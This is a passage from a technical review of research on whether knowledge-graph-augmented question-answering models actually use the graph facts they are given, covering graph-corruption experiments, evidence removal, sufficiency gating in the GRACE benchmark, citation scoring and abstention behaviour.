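On CommonsenseQA, the real graph added 3.8 points. All four simple alterations eliminated that gain, so MHGRN was using something in the graph that random falsehoods destroy. The learned corruption preserved just over half of the gain, although its triples were about as implausible as those from simple replacement. Some false relations can therefore replace true ones for this model, but they are special cases that a search has to find.

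Simple replacement reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA to the no-graph level once 60% of the edges had changed, while swapping did so only once all of them had. With the learned corruption, accuracy stayed above that level however many edges were changed.

Deleting triples did the most damage on CommonsenseQA but barely lowered the similarity score, because the remaining triples were still true. The score measures whether those triples are plausible, not whether there are enough of them to answer a question.

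On OpenBookQA, none of the alterations lowered MHGRN's accuracy by more than one point, compared with a six-point gain from using the graph. These small drops don't clearly show that the model ignores what the triples mean, because removing the facts altogether also did little harm. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros, so that no graph facts reached the answer, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, to 66.40. About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on having the facts at test time. Training with a graph may have improved the rest of the model. On CommonsenseQA, the same control lowered accuracy to 53.99, close to the no-graph score.

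The problem therefore differs between the two benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a path could accompany a correct answer that the model would usually have given anyway. On CommonsenseQA, the graph did affect the answers, but the model could benefit from relations that make no sense to a reader.

### Ratings of the explanation paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's explanations for a sample of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each answer option, the raters judged whether the path with the highest attention weight made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and the answer option (usability). A majority vote settled each rating, and both scales run from 0 to 1.

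| Benchmark and graph | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, original | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, learned corruption | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, original | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, learned corruption | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. Raters found the path from the original graph, (print, antonym, handwritten), sensible, but not the path from the corrupted graph, (print, not desires, handwritten).

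The low scores for the original graph matter more, because they mean that even true triples made poor explanations. But the ratings are rough. Agreement between the raters (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also saw a path for every option, so most paths belonged to wrong answers, which may have lowered the usability scores. The small usability differences between the original and corrupted graphs mean little. The drop in readability on OpenBookQA is larger, but it also comes from a small sample.

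These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether the highlighted path led to the answer. A high attention weight can't show this by itself either. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use graph information in a way that makes sense to people, and they leave it to future work to develop explanations that are both plausible and faithful.

### Other reasons for the high accuracy

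Raman and colleagues offer two explanations for their results that are more favourable. First, the models may be robust to noise and able to use whatever signal is left in a bad graph, which would be useful in practice because real graphs contain errors. This explanation fits the learned corruption, which keeps every link between entities and changes only the labels. But a model with general robustness to noise would also have withstood the simple alterations on CommonsenseQA, and MHGRN did not.

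The second is that ConceptNet already contains bad relations, and changing a relation can repair one by accident. This might explain why RN, a simpler model they also tested, scored 67.30 on OpenBookQA with the learned corruption and 66.80 with the real graph. But repairs can't have been the main effect, because the similarity scores fell too far and people found the OpenBookQA paths harder to read.

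In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a graph encoder that holds a single number for each entity and edge and adds these numbers along the links. It outperformed more elaborate graph encoders on both benchmarks, even though it starts with no information about what each entity is. They conclude that the elaborate encoders may do little more than count. A model that counts suitable connections can benefit from a graph without following any one path to the answer. In that case, the path with the highest attention weight would be a poor summary of why the model chose its answer.

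### From graph encoders to prompted models

A prompted language model reads triples as words, so a false relation can mislead it in a way that a relabelled edge might not mislead MHGRN. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, applied the four simple alterations to prompts. Their questions, such as why Nixon resigned, needed paragraph-long answers, and the facts came from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. They scored answers with FActScore, which splits an answer into single claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports.

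GPT-4o scored 55.3% with no graph, 72.5% with separate triples and 75.3% with a connected subgraph. Once about half of the edges were false, answers based on triples or paths scored worse than a chain of thought with no graph. Answers based on subgraphs were less affected. Sui and colleagues present this result as encouraging, because real graphs contain far fewer errors. The drop in scores is also evidence that the models use the facts they receive.

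An earlier comparison, *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Replacing entities in the supplied subgraph generally did more harm than deleting them, and ChatGPT lost more accuracy than the smaller Vicuna models. Canedo also cites an attack in which misleading triples cut the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%.

A drop in average accuracy doesn't reveal where any particular answer came from. Dell’Oro (2026), in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, looked at this more directly by changing the correct answers wherever they occurred in the graphs for 1,462 WebQSP questions. Some changes were slight. Others replaced the answer with a meaningless string of eight characters, except where the answer was a year or a number. GPT-4.1-nano then answered from paths that Reasoning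 on Graphs or graph-constrained reasoning had found:

| Source of paths | Change to the answer | Followed the altered graph | Gave the original answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | Slight | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | Meaningless string | 7% | 35% | 58% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | Meaningless string | 24% | 21% | 55% |

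The original answers were no longer in the graphs, so the model must have recalled or guessed them. Failed searches explain only a little of this, because Reasoning on Graphs had found at least one path to the altered answer for 87% of the questions, whichever way the answer had changed. The model usually accepted the altered answer if it was believable and rejected it if it was meaningless. A larger model, GPT-4.1, behaved similarly on a sample of 86 questions. With the meaningless strings and paths from Reasoning on Graphs, it gave the original answer 57% of the time.

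Raman and colleagues' work therefore still shows that a correct answer next to a path doesn't mean the path produced it, but their finding that nonsense relations can work as well as true ones may not carry over. Sui and colleagues did not try a learned corruption, so their results don't show whether a search could find false graphs that leave a prompted model's answers intact. In more controlled experiments since then, Canedo replaced whole subgraphs, and Pham and colleagues altered one graph in several matched ways.

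### Finding influential evidence by removing it

Corrupting a whole graph tests how a model behaves in general. To explain a single answer, researchers can instead remove one piece of evidence at a time and check whether the answer changes. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical multiple-choice questions.

A language model first extracts triples from medical articles, producing a graph of about 53,000 entities and 133,000 edges. Each triple is stored with a reference to its source article. For each question, a program finds the shortest path between the entities mentioned. A model turns the path into a paragraph, which guides retrieval and supplies context for the answer. The system then repeats the process with one entity, relation or triple removed. It tells the user which element's removal changed the answer most often and links that element to its source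 article.

Their example is a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped (pulmonary hypoplasia) because there was too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which in turn happened because the kidneys never formed. The question is whether doctors would class this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieved two triples that meet at persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn (PPHN), in which the blood pressure in a baby's lungs stays too high after birth:

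- (pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN)
- (PPHN, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

With both triples, the model answered "an association". It answered "a sequence" when the middle entity was missing, and also when only the relation *has risk factor* was missing. The explanation therefore gives PPHN as the most important condition for answering the question.

But "a sequence" is the correct answer, since the condition is known as Potter sequence. The supposedly most important evidence apparently led the model to the wrong answer. The explanation may correctly identify what influenced the model, but a reader could easily take it as medical support. A developer who knew the right answer could use the same result to find the bad evidence.

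The example also shows that the method can be fragile. Removing the entire second triple left the answer, "an association", unchanged, even though removing only the relation from that triple had changed it. Taking out an entity or a relation leaves a broken statement, such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for". The model may have reacted to the broken text as much as to the missing fact.

Balanos and colleagues report that removing whole triples had the strongest effect. For each question, they compared which kind of removal changed the answer most often:

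| Question set | Total | Entity | Relation | Whole triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The three counts in each row add up to the total, so they appear to show which removal had the most effect on each question. They do not measure how often each removal changed the answer. A whole triple also contains more information than a single entity or relation, so its higher count is unsurprising.

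Removals near the start of a path changed answers more often than later ones. Diseases, symptoms and body parts were the most influential kinds of entity, but diseases and symptoms are also the two most common kinds in the graph. Balanos and colleagues also found that, within a path, the entities with the most and the fewest connections mattered most. This is hard to interpret on short paths, because two of the entities on a three-entity path usually have either the most or the fewest connections.

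KGRAG-Ex's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer model calls. It needed 20 per MMLU question, compared with an average of 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes a few words at a time from the retrieved text. Balanos and colleagues didn't test whether KGRAG-Ex's explanations were as accurate as RAG-Ex's.

Deleting a triple may also leave the answer unchanged even if the model used it, because another path can support the same answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the triple.

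## Correct, wrong and missing evidence given to six language models

Canedo removed all the relevant facts at once instead of one triple at a time. In experiments from September 2026, six language models answered the same questions with the right subgraph, with a subgraph from another question, and with no facts. Their scores depended heavily on having the right subgraph, but also on what the prompt told them to do when it was missing.

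### Three kinds of evidence and two prompts

The 125 questions come from two benchmarks with reference queries for Wikidata. LC-QuAD 2.0 supplied 82 questions of one or two hops, and QALD-10 supplied 43 of three or more. For each question, a program used the reference query to build a subgraph of 50 triples, made up of the answer path and true facts about nearby entities. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The whole study has 16 experiments and 30,841 trials.

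In the wrong-evidence condition, each question came with another question's subgraph. A question about French money might come with 50 facts about a South Korean university. Those facts are true but irrelevant, unlike the false triples that Raman and colleagues put into ConceptNet.

Canedo used two main prompts. The strict prompt allows only the provided facts and demands, in a fixed format, an answer and the triples used. The permissive prompt tells the model to use the information "along with your own knowledge", much as MindMap's prompt does, and asks for no citations. The figures are F1 scores, computed over words:

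| Evidence supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (different wording) |

The 0.299 isn't fully comparable with the other figures in its column because it came from a third prompt, with the instruction to answer to the best of the model's knowledge. Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts.

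### Whether the answers came from the graph

Under the strict prompt, the models scored almost nothing without the right facts, because the instruction stopped them from answering from memory. When they were allowed to do so, they scored more than eight times as high on the same questions with no facts provided. Rewording the instruction as "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below" lowered the no-facts score further, to 0.019.

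The strict scores therefore fit two different kinds of model. Suppose one model has learned that France uses the euro, but under the strict prompt it gives that answer only if it finds a supporting triple. It would answer correctly with the right subgraph and decline in the other two conditions. A model that had never learned this fact and read the answer from the graph would get the same scores. Both models' answers depend on the graph, but only the second would be sure to repeat an error in it.

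Telling them apart requires a graph that contradicts the model's memory, as in Dell'Oro's experiments. Dell'Oro tried deliberately comical replacements as well as the slight changes and the meaningless strings. With paths from graph-constrained reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano followed the comical replacements in 63% of cases and the slight changes in 64%. With paths from Reasoning on Graphs, the figures were 42% and 50%. An absurd answer in the graph was therefore not enough to make the model answer from memory most of the time.

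Under the permissive prompt, the models still scored 0.231 with the wrong subgraph. Nearly all of this came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they couldn't. A company's private graph contains facts that no model has memorized, so the 0.231 doesn't show that the models are robust to wrong evidence.

The drop from 0.627 to 0.231 also mixes two effects. The models no longer had the useful facts, and the irrelevant ones may have discouraged them from using their memory. Isolating the second effect would require comparing wrong facts with no facts under the same prompt. The closest available comparison, 0.231 against 0.299, used different prompts, which could account for some or all of the 0.068 difference.

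Irrelevant facts raised GPT-5's score from 0.334 with no facts to 0.387, and GPT-5 Mini's from 0.282 to 0.356, while Haiku 4.5 lost nearly everything and scored 0.027. Canedo argues that the prompts' wording is unlikely to have caused this difference, since every model received the same prompts. But models can react differently to the same wording, so it remains unclear how far irrelevant facts suppress memory.

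Irrelevant facts are also less harmful than misleading ones, such as those that cut the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%.

### Declining or answering wrongly

Canedo interprets the near-zero strict scores as models declining to answer. F1 can't confirm this, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, and the paper doesn't count refusals. The paper also states that models given wrong triples "do not signal that the context is wrong", which is hard to reconcile with widespread refusals.

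Other models often answer when they should decline. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They paired each question with two versions of a text, one containing the key information and one minimally edited to remove it. The models were supposed to answer only from the text. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the questions whose text lacked the key information. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28%, and 57% when it reasoned at length first.

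Some of these answers were correct, which suggests that the models had recalled them. The best of the 39 models both answered correctly with the full text and declined with the edited one for only 64% of questions. Models may find it easier to notice that the answer is missing from Canedo's wrong subgraphs, which were about something else, than from the edited texts, which still looked relevant. However, the two studies also tested different models.

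### Why the cost of the strict instruction is unknown

In the top row of the table, the strict prompt scores 0.579 and the permissive prompt 0.627. This gap depends on how the scoring program reads the replies, so it is not a reliable measure of the effect of forbidding memory when the facts are right.

The program first looks for a line beginning with "Answer:". Replies to the strict prompt always have one, as the prompt requires. Replies to the permissive prompt often don't, so the program then looks for the answer in the free text. This fallback recovered answers in 76 trials, all under the permissive prompt. The strict prompt did worse than the permissive one by 0.045 with the fallback on, but better by 0.039 with it off. Both differences are statistically significant and come from the same replies, so collecting more data would not settle which prompt does better.

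Canedo therefore gives no figure for how much the instruction reduces performance. A fair test would request the same format under both prompts and check that the program parses both sets of replies equally well before comparing results. It would also have to test the ban on using memory and the demand for citations separately, since the strict prompt imposes both.

### A retracted finding

Prompt wording had already produced one false result. In an initial comparison, graph facts seemed to help on one- and two-hop questions but to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions. Canedo took this as evidence that a graph written out as text interferes with longer reasoning, but later retracted that claim.

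The comparison had set the correct subgraph with the strict prompt against no facts with the freer prompt. One condition had facts and a ban on memory, and the other had neither. If a model knew an answer that was missing from the subgraph, the ban alone could make the graph look harmful. With the strict prompt in both conditions, the apparent harm disappeared:

| Hops | Questions | F1 with no facts | F1 with correct subgraph | Difference |
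|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 | +0.809 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 | +0.521 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 | +0.268 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 | +0.147 |

The four-hop gain is not statistically significant, and seven of the 12 questions showed no benefit.

The mistake is easy to make. A researcher who removes the facts from a prompt naturally also deletes the instruction to use only those facts, because it looks pointless without them. Canedo suspects that other studies contain the same flaw but did not survey them.

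Using the same prompt in both conditions ensures that only the evidence differs, but the prompt also determines what the comparison measures. A strict baseline measures what facts add when the model is not allowed to use its memory, while a free baseline measures what they add to what the model already knows. Canedo uses this difference to explain the contrast with Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who used a free baseline and found that a graph of familiar medical facts added nothing. In one of their tests, four OpenAI models scored 100% on 24 textbook facts both with and without the graph. A strict baseline would probably have shown a large gain on those facts.

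The retraction also doesn't prove that graph facts never lower scores. With the permissive prompt and the correct subgraph, the models scored 0.425 on four-hop questions, compared with 0.545 from memory alone. Canedo leaves the question open because the prompts differ here too and there are only 12 questions.

### Subgraphs without the answer

The graph seems to help less as questions need more hops, but the experiments can't show that the hops are the reason. All the one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD and all the longer ones from QALD, so other differences between the benchmarks could explain the drop.

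The LC-QuAD subgraphs also contain all the listed answers more often, in 76 of 82 cases compared with only 16 of 43 for QALD. When asked where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the models received facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, because the program had linked the question to the wrong Alexander. Canedo left such subgraphs in the "correct" condition because all the trials had already used them.

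This affects how to read the overall score of 0.579. With their supposedly correct subgraphs and the strict prompt, the models scored 0.710 on LC-QuAD and 0.270 on QALD. From memory alone, they scored 0.231 on LC-QuAD and 0.427 on QALD. On QALD, then, a model that followed the strict prompt was often withholding an answer it could have given correctly from memory, because its evidence was insufficient. This is the right behaviour for a system whose citations are supposed to justify its answers, but it lowers the F1 score.

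### Keeping the answer path and replacing the rest

A search rarely loses every relevant fact. More often, it finds the answer path along with a lot of irrelevant material. To test this, Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt, held the total at 50 triples and replaced some or all of the others with triples from another question's subgraph. Four of the six models took part, all with the strict prompt:

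| Surrounding triples replaced | Answer F1 | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| 100% | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Replacing all the surrounding triples changed F1 by +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The change doesn't seem to be small merely because the models recalled answers from memory, since on the 48 questions they could not answer unaided it was +0.015, also indistinguishable from zero. The number of triples made no clear difference either. On the 77 questions that Canedo tested with different numbers of triples, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone and 0.730 with 50 triples.

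Accuracy therefore depended far more on whether the answer path was present than on what surrounded it. This fits the results of Cattaneo and colleagues, whose model did worse on question types where the shortest paths left out more of the necessary triples.

However, the test was milder than it sounds. The answer path averaged 23 triples, so about half of the prompt stayed relevant even after full replacement. The replacement triples were also easy to dismiss. Facts about a South Korean university are unlikely to confuse a model asked for a currency, whereas a triple giving France's former currency might. The subgraphs came from reference queries and not from a search, so the experiment does not show how often a real system would find the answer path.

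In another experiment, the models received the facts one hop at a time. Each step contained only the correct triples for that hop and the answer from the previous step. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the models received the full subgraph. Canedo suggests that the models need the whole path at once. Think-on-Graph also works hop by hop, but its model chooses where to go next, so the result may not apply to it.

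### Scoring the citations

The evidence score is the share of cited triples found in the supplied subgraph. The program that computes it recognizes six ways of writing a triple, including arrows, parentheses and ordinary sentences, and accepts approximate matches. The score averaged 0.85 across the six models and the seven text formats in which Canedo wrote the graphs.

The program can count a real fact as fabricated when a model cites it in an unfamiliar notation. When the graphs were in Cypher, a database language, the score was at first 0.686. The models had cited real triples by Cypher's internal labels, such as `n0` for Sungkyunkwan University, and the program did not recognize them. After a correction, the score was 0.839.

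Turtle, another text format, produced the highest answer F1 of the seven formats, 0.589, but the lowest score for cited evidence, 0.796. The two formats that show relations only as Wikidata codes scored about 0.50 on answers, while the other five scored at least 0.58. The codes, which few people can read, were apparently harder for the models too, although the formats also differ in syntax.

Canedo doesn't report what the models cited when the whole subgraph was wrong. The permissive prompt didn't ask for citations, and the paper gives no evidence score for the strict one. The closest result is from the replacement test, where the evidence score fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as irrelevant triples filled the rest of the prompt. Canedo concludes that the models cited irrelevant triples somewhat more often.

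This explanation doesn't follow from the score's definition. An irrelevant triple in the prompt is still part of the supplied subgraph, so citing it should count as a match. The explanation works if the program compared citations with the original subgraph instead. Otherwise, the drop means that slightly more of the cited triples were in neither the answer path nor the material around it.

Even a perfect evidence score wouldn't rule out post-rationalization. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a model that already knows the capital of Germany cites a document that only mentions Berlin. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the possibility that models choose citations by shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document. Triples chosen either way would pass Canedo's check as long as they were in the prompt.

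A model asked for its evidence before its answer can't fit the citations to an answer it has already written. In 1,500 trials with all six models, this order raised the evidence score by 0.028 and lowered answer F1 by 0.021. If the models had been building their answers from the cited triples, better citations should have improved the answers, or at least not made them worse. But both changes are small, and the paper gives no confidence interval for either. Even when the evidence is written first, a model may already have settled on its answer, for example by recalling "euro" as soon as it reads the question.

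## GRACE: one question with five versions of its evidence graph

Canedo's wrong subgraphs were about other topics, but a graph can also hold relevant facts and lack only the decisive link. GRACE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, pairs each of 4,028 questions with five versions of a graph, one of which lacks only that link.

### Five graphs for the Paris question

The questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, which also supplied Canedo's shorter questions. For each of 6,046 candidates, a program ran the reference query on Wikidata and kept the answer path along with some neighbouring triples. It then altered this intact graph in four ways and dropped the question if any version failed a check. For the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the versions are:

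| Version | What the graph holds | Expected response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The path from Paris through France to the euro | Euro | Use of sufficient evidence (the baseline) |
| Severed path | The link to the euro is gone, but (Paris, capital of, France) remains | Insufficient information | Sufficiency |
| Plausible distractors | The full path, plus (France, former currency, French franc) | Euro | Sufficiency: which triple establishes the answer |
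| Highly connected distractors | The full path, plus links to hubs such as Europe and the EU | Euro | Sufficiency: whether prominent but irrelevant entities draw the model away |
| Substituted answer | The French franc in place of the euro | French franc | Faithfulness |

For all five graphs, the model chooses from the same four options in the same order: the true answer, the substituted one, "Insufficient information to answer" and another wrong answer. No version tests provenance or plausibility, because the model cites no triples and nobody reads the graphs.

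Pham and colleagues score each version separately and then average the five scores. The average can be misleading on its own. A model that ignored the graph and always gave the true answer from memory would score 100% on three versions and 0% on the severed and substituted ones, for an average of 60%. A model that always declined to answer would average 20%.

### Scoring each fact and the whole graph

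Pham and colleagues also built a method for handling such graphs. They place a small neural network in front of a language model and leave the language model's weights unchanged.

1. The network turns the question and each triple into vectors. Triples that share an entity count as neighbours, as the two Paris triples do through France.
2. Over several layers, each triple's vector takes in information from its neighbours, from all the other triples and from the question.
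3. The network gives each triple a relevance score and the whole graph a support score, *c*, all between 0 and 1.
4. A program compares *c* with a threshold, τ, to decide whether the language model should answer.

The decision rule is:

answer = "Insufficient information", if c < τ

answer = G(q, O, S, g), if c ≥ τ

*G* is the language model, *q* the question, *O* the options and *S* the supplied graph. The guidance, *g*, consists of notes that give the relevance scores and show which triples are connected. The prompt still contains every triple, so the guidance can't improve the answer by adding or removing facts.

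Training used 4,250 questions, each with its intact and severed graphs. The relevance scores learn to pick out the triples that severing removes. The support score learns to rank each intact graph above its severed version by a margin, *m*. If *s* is the support score before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1, the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(m − s(intact) + s(severed)))

With a margin of 1, scores of 3 for the intact graph and 0.5 for the severed one give a loss of 0.20, while equal scores give 1.31. A similar loss pairs each intact graph with another item's question, so that the network can't just give high scores to graphs that look complete. The result is a learned estimate, whereas Jwa and colleagues' derivability check tests whether an answer follows.

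Deciding when to abstain takes more than ranking each pair correctly, because one threshold has to work for every question. Suppose the Paris graphs get support scores of 0.9 intact and 0.7 severed, while another question's graphs get 0.6 and 0.2. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold accepts both intact graphs and rejects both severed ones. Pham and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest average accuracy over the five versions on 300 separate questions. Four of the five versions should be answered, which favours a low threshold. A higher one would probably suit an application whose graphs more often lack the needed fact.

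### More accurate with the path, less accurate without it

The language model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from Alibaba, compressed to run on less memory. It is far from the strongest available: Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page ranks a hosted version 106th of 248 models. Accuracy on three of the versions was as follows:

| Setup | Intact | Severed path | Plausible distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
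| Graph alone | 62.76% | 55.41% | 62.14% |
| Graph and relevance guidance | 69.02% | 47.39% | 66.63% |
| Graph, guidance and sufficiency gate | 69.02% | 67.85% | 60.10% |

Relevance guidance raised accuracy on every version that supported an answer, with the largest gain, 7.55 points, on the substituted graphs. On severed graphs it lowered accuracy by 8 points. Adding the gate more than made up for that loss and did not lower accuracy on intact graphs. Together, guidance and the gate raised average accuracy over all five versions from 57.17% to 62.78%, a gain of 5.61 points (95% confidence interval 5.04 to 6.17).

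Abstaining is always correct on a severed graph, so all the remaining errors there, 32% of cases, came from graphs that the gate let through. The network had ranked every intact graph above its severed version on the validation questions, so the problem was the threshold.

A method can easily score well on severed graphs by abstaining too often. Pham and colleagues also tested a retrieval method modelled on an earlier system, FAICO. It scored 69.86% on severed graphs, slightly better than their own method, but only 31.33% on intact ones.

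GRACE also tests programs that decide from the question alone whether to consult the graph. One such program skipped the graph for 68% of questions. Its accuracy was 2.32 points lower on average than when the graph was always used, and 9.66 points lower on substituted graphs. A program that sees only the question must make the same choice for all five versions, although the right response differs between them.

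### Why relevant facts can mislead

When the link to the euro is missing, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant. The guidance draws the model's attention to this triple, and the link to France makes the euro easy to recall. Pham and colleagues suggest that the guidance amplifies such remaining clues. GRACE counts "euro" as wrong here because the graph no longer supports it, even though it is true. The scores don't separate these answers from false ones, so the guidance may have increased unsupported answers more than false ones.

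When the evidence is text, partial evidence does lead models to false answers. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked models which disease a drug treats. For lovastatin, the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may mention only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of questions when the passage named neither the disease nor its family, and 55.3% when it named only the family. Its wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18.1%.

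Those figures compare different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited passages that had named the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the disease was replaced with its family than when the sentence naming it was deleted. The family name rules out most diseases, which makes a guess seem safe. Telling the models to abstain when a passage gave only a broad category did not solve the problem.

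Context seems to discourage abstention more generally. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions with no retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that change is welcome, since the text often contained the answer, but both models also gave wrong answers when it did not. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) explicitly told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions, and some also refused many they could have answered from the documents.

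The effect of a missing triple also depends on its position in the graph. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed up to about 30% of the triples from the graphs for 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems, including MindMap and Think-on-Graph. Removing triples at or near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples that touched the question's entities but not the answer changed F1 by less than five points for each of the ten systems built on language models.

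That apparent robustness may be the behaviour that GRACE penalizes. If a graph loses (Paris, capital of, France) but keeps (France, currency, euro), a model can fill in the missing link from memory and get a perfect F1 score for an answer that the graph no longer establishes. But some of the triples that Wang and colleagues removed were only background, so the small effect of removing them doesn't always mean that a model filled a gap.

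### What the gate may have learned

About 99% of the severed graphs in GRACE contain the words "Unknown entity", as if the Paris graph listed France's currency as "Unknown entity". This is a serious flaw, because a program that declined whenever those words appeared would score about 99% on severed graphs without judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Real graphs with missing facts usually contain no such cue. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exploit the cue in GRACE.

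The gate can't have relied entirely on the cue, because it let through at least 32% of the severed graphs. But the cue was also in the training graphs and could account for much of the network's perfect ranking. Severed graphs account for about 44% of the method's total gain. The average gain on the other four versions was 3.9 points, which is probably the safer estimate of how much the method helps.

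Cues like this are common when researchers create insufficient evidence by deletion. Chen and colleagues found that on one set of questions, counting the passages was enough to rank the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence 89% of the time. Researchers can keep the number of passages constant by replacing the needed passage with a related one. In the Paris graph, for example, they could replace the currency triple with (France, member of, European Union). Replacement can leave cues too, since the new passage often shares fewer words with the question.

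A separate check for sufficiency still seems feasible for text when such cues are partly controlled. Chen and colleagues combined three small scorers, which assess whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether together they are enough. The combined check ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six datasets. A leading commercial model, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, reached 78.4%. Chen and colleagues did not test the check on graphs.

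### Rejecting good evidence

The gate also rejects some graphs that contain the answer. On graphs with plausible distractors, guidance alone reached 66.63% accuracy, but adding the gate lowered it to 60.10%, below the unaided model's 62.14%. The training examples of insufficient graphs all had a severed path, so training did little to teach the network that a path remains complete when a distracting triple is added beside it.

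Better training could reduce such errors, but *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that no gate applying a hard rule to an incomplete graph alone can both reject every false unsupported answer and keep every true answer missing from the graph. If the graph contains nothing about France's currency, for example, the euro and the rupee are equally unsupported, so the gate must accept both or reject both.

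Rejecting both also loses correct answers, so Joren and colleagues advise against always abstaining when the context is insufficient. They combine the sufficiency judgement with the model's confidence in its answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 percentage points. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it can accept a confident answer that the evidence doesn't establish.

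### Multiple choice and substituted facts

Multiple choice makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The option "Insufficient information to answer" shows the model that it may decline. A program could also score full marks on the intact, severed and substituted Paris graphs without reading any relation, by choosing whichever currency appears in the graph and declining if neither does. This shortcut fails on the graph with the plausible distractor, because both currencies appear there. Rayeed and colleagues found that answer options can matter a great deal. In a small test without them, no model produced the exact disease from a passage that named only its family.

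Even so, the model with the intact graph and no help chose correctly only 62.76% of the time. Faulty questions may explain some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues judged only 38.34% of 60 sampled items from LC-QuAD and its successor to be correct. Pham and colleagues reran the queries, which should have fixed outdated answers but can't fix badly worded questions or queries that don't match their questions.

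How a model should respond to a substituted answer is also debatable. A model that answers "French franc" has followed its evidence, which a test of faithfulness should reward, but it has told the user something false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise replaces the correct answer in a text with a plausible wrong one, but counts only abstention as correct. Nothing in the Paris graph contradicts the franc, so to abstain, a model would have to detect the conflict with its own memory. Abstaining whenever the two conflict would protect users from a corrupted graph, but it would also make the system reject a correct new fact, such as a change of currency after the model's training ended.

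## GraphEval and its successors: splitting a written answer into checkable triples

The systems so far have a model answer from a graph, but many answers, such as a summary of a news article or a reply drawn from a company's documents, have no graph behind them. A checker can still build a graph from the finished answer by extracting triples, then compare each triple with the source text. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simple method of this kind. It counts an answer as hallucinated if at least one claim is inconsistent with the source text, whether or not the claim is true. The method therefore tests whether the text supports the answer, but doesn't test faithfulness.

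### From two sentences to triples

GraphEval works in four steps. A single prompt to a language model, Claude 2 in the experiments, covers the first three.

1. Entity detection: the model lists the people, places, dates and other things in the answer.
2. Coreference resolution: it finds different expressions for the same entity, so that "he" or "it" becomes a name.
3. Relation extraction: it joins the entities into triples.
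4. An entailment model compares each triple with the whole source and estimates the probability that the triple is a hallucination. Above 0.5, the program flags the triple, and one flagged triple is enough to flag the answer.

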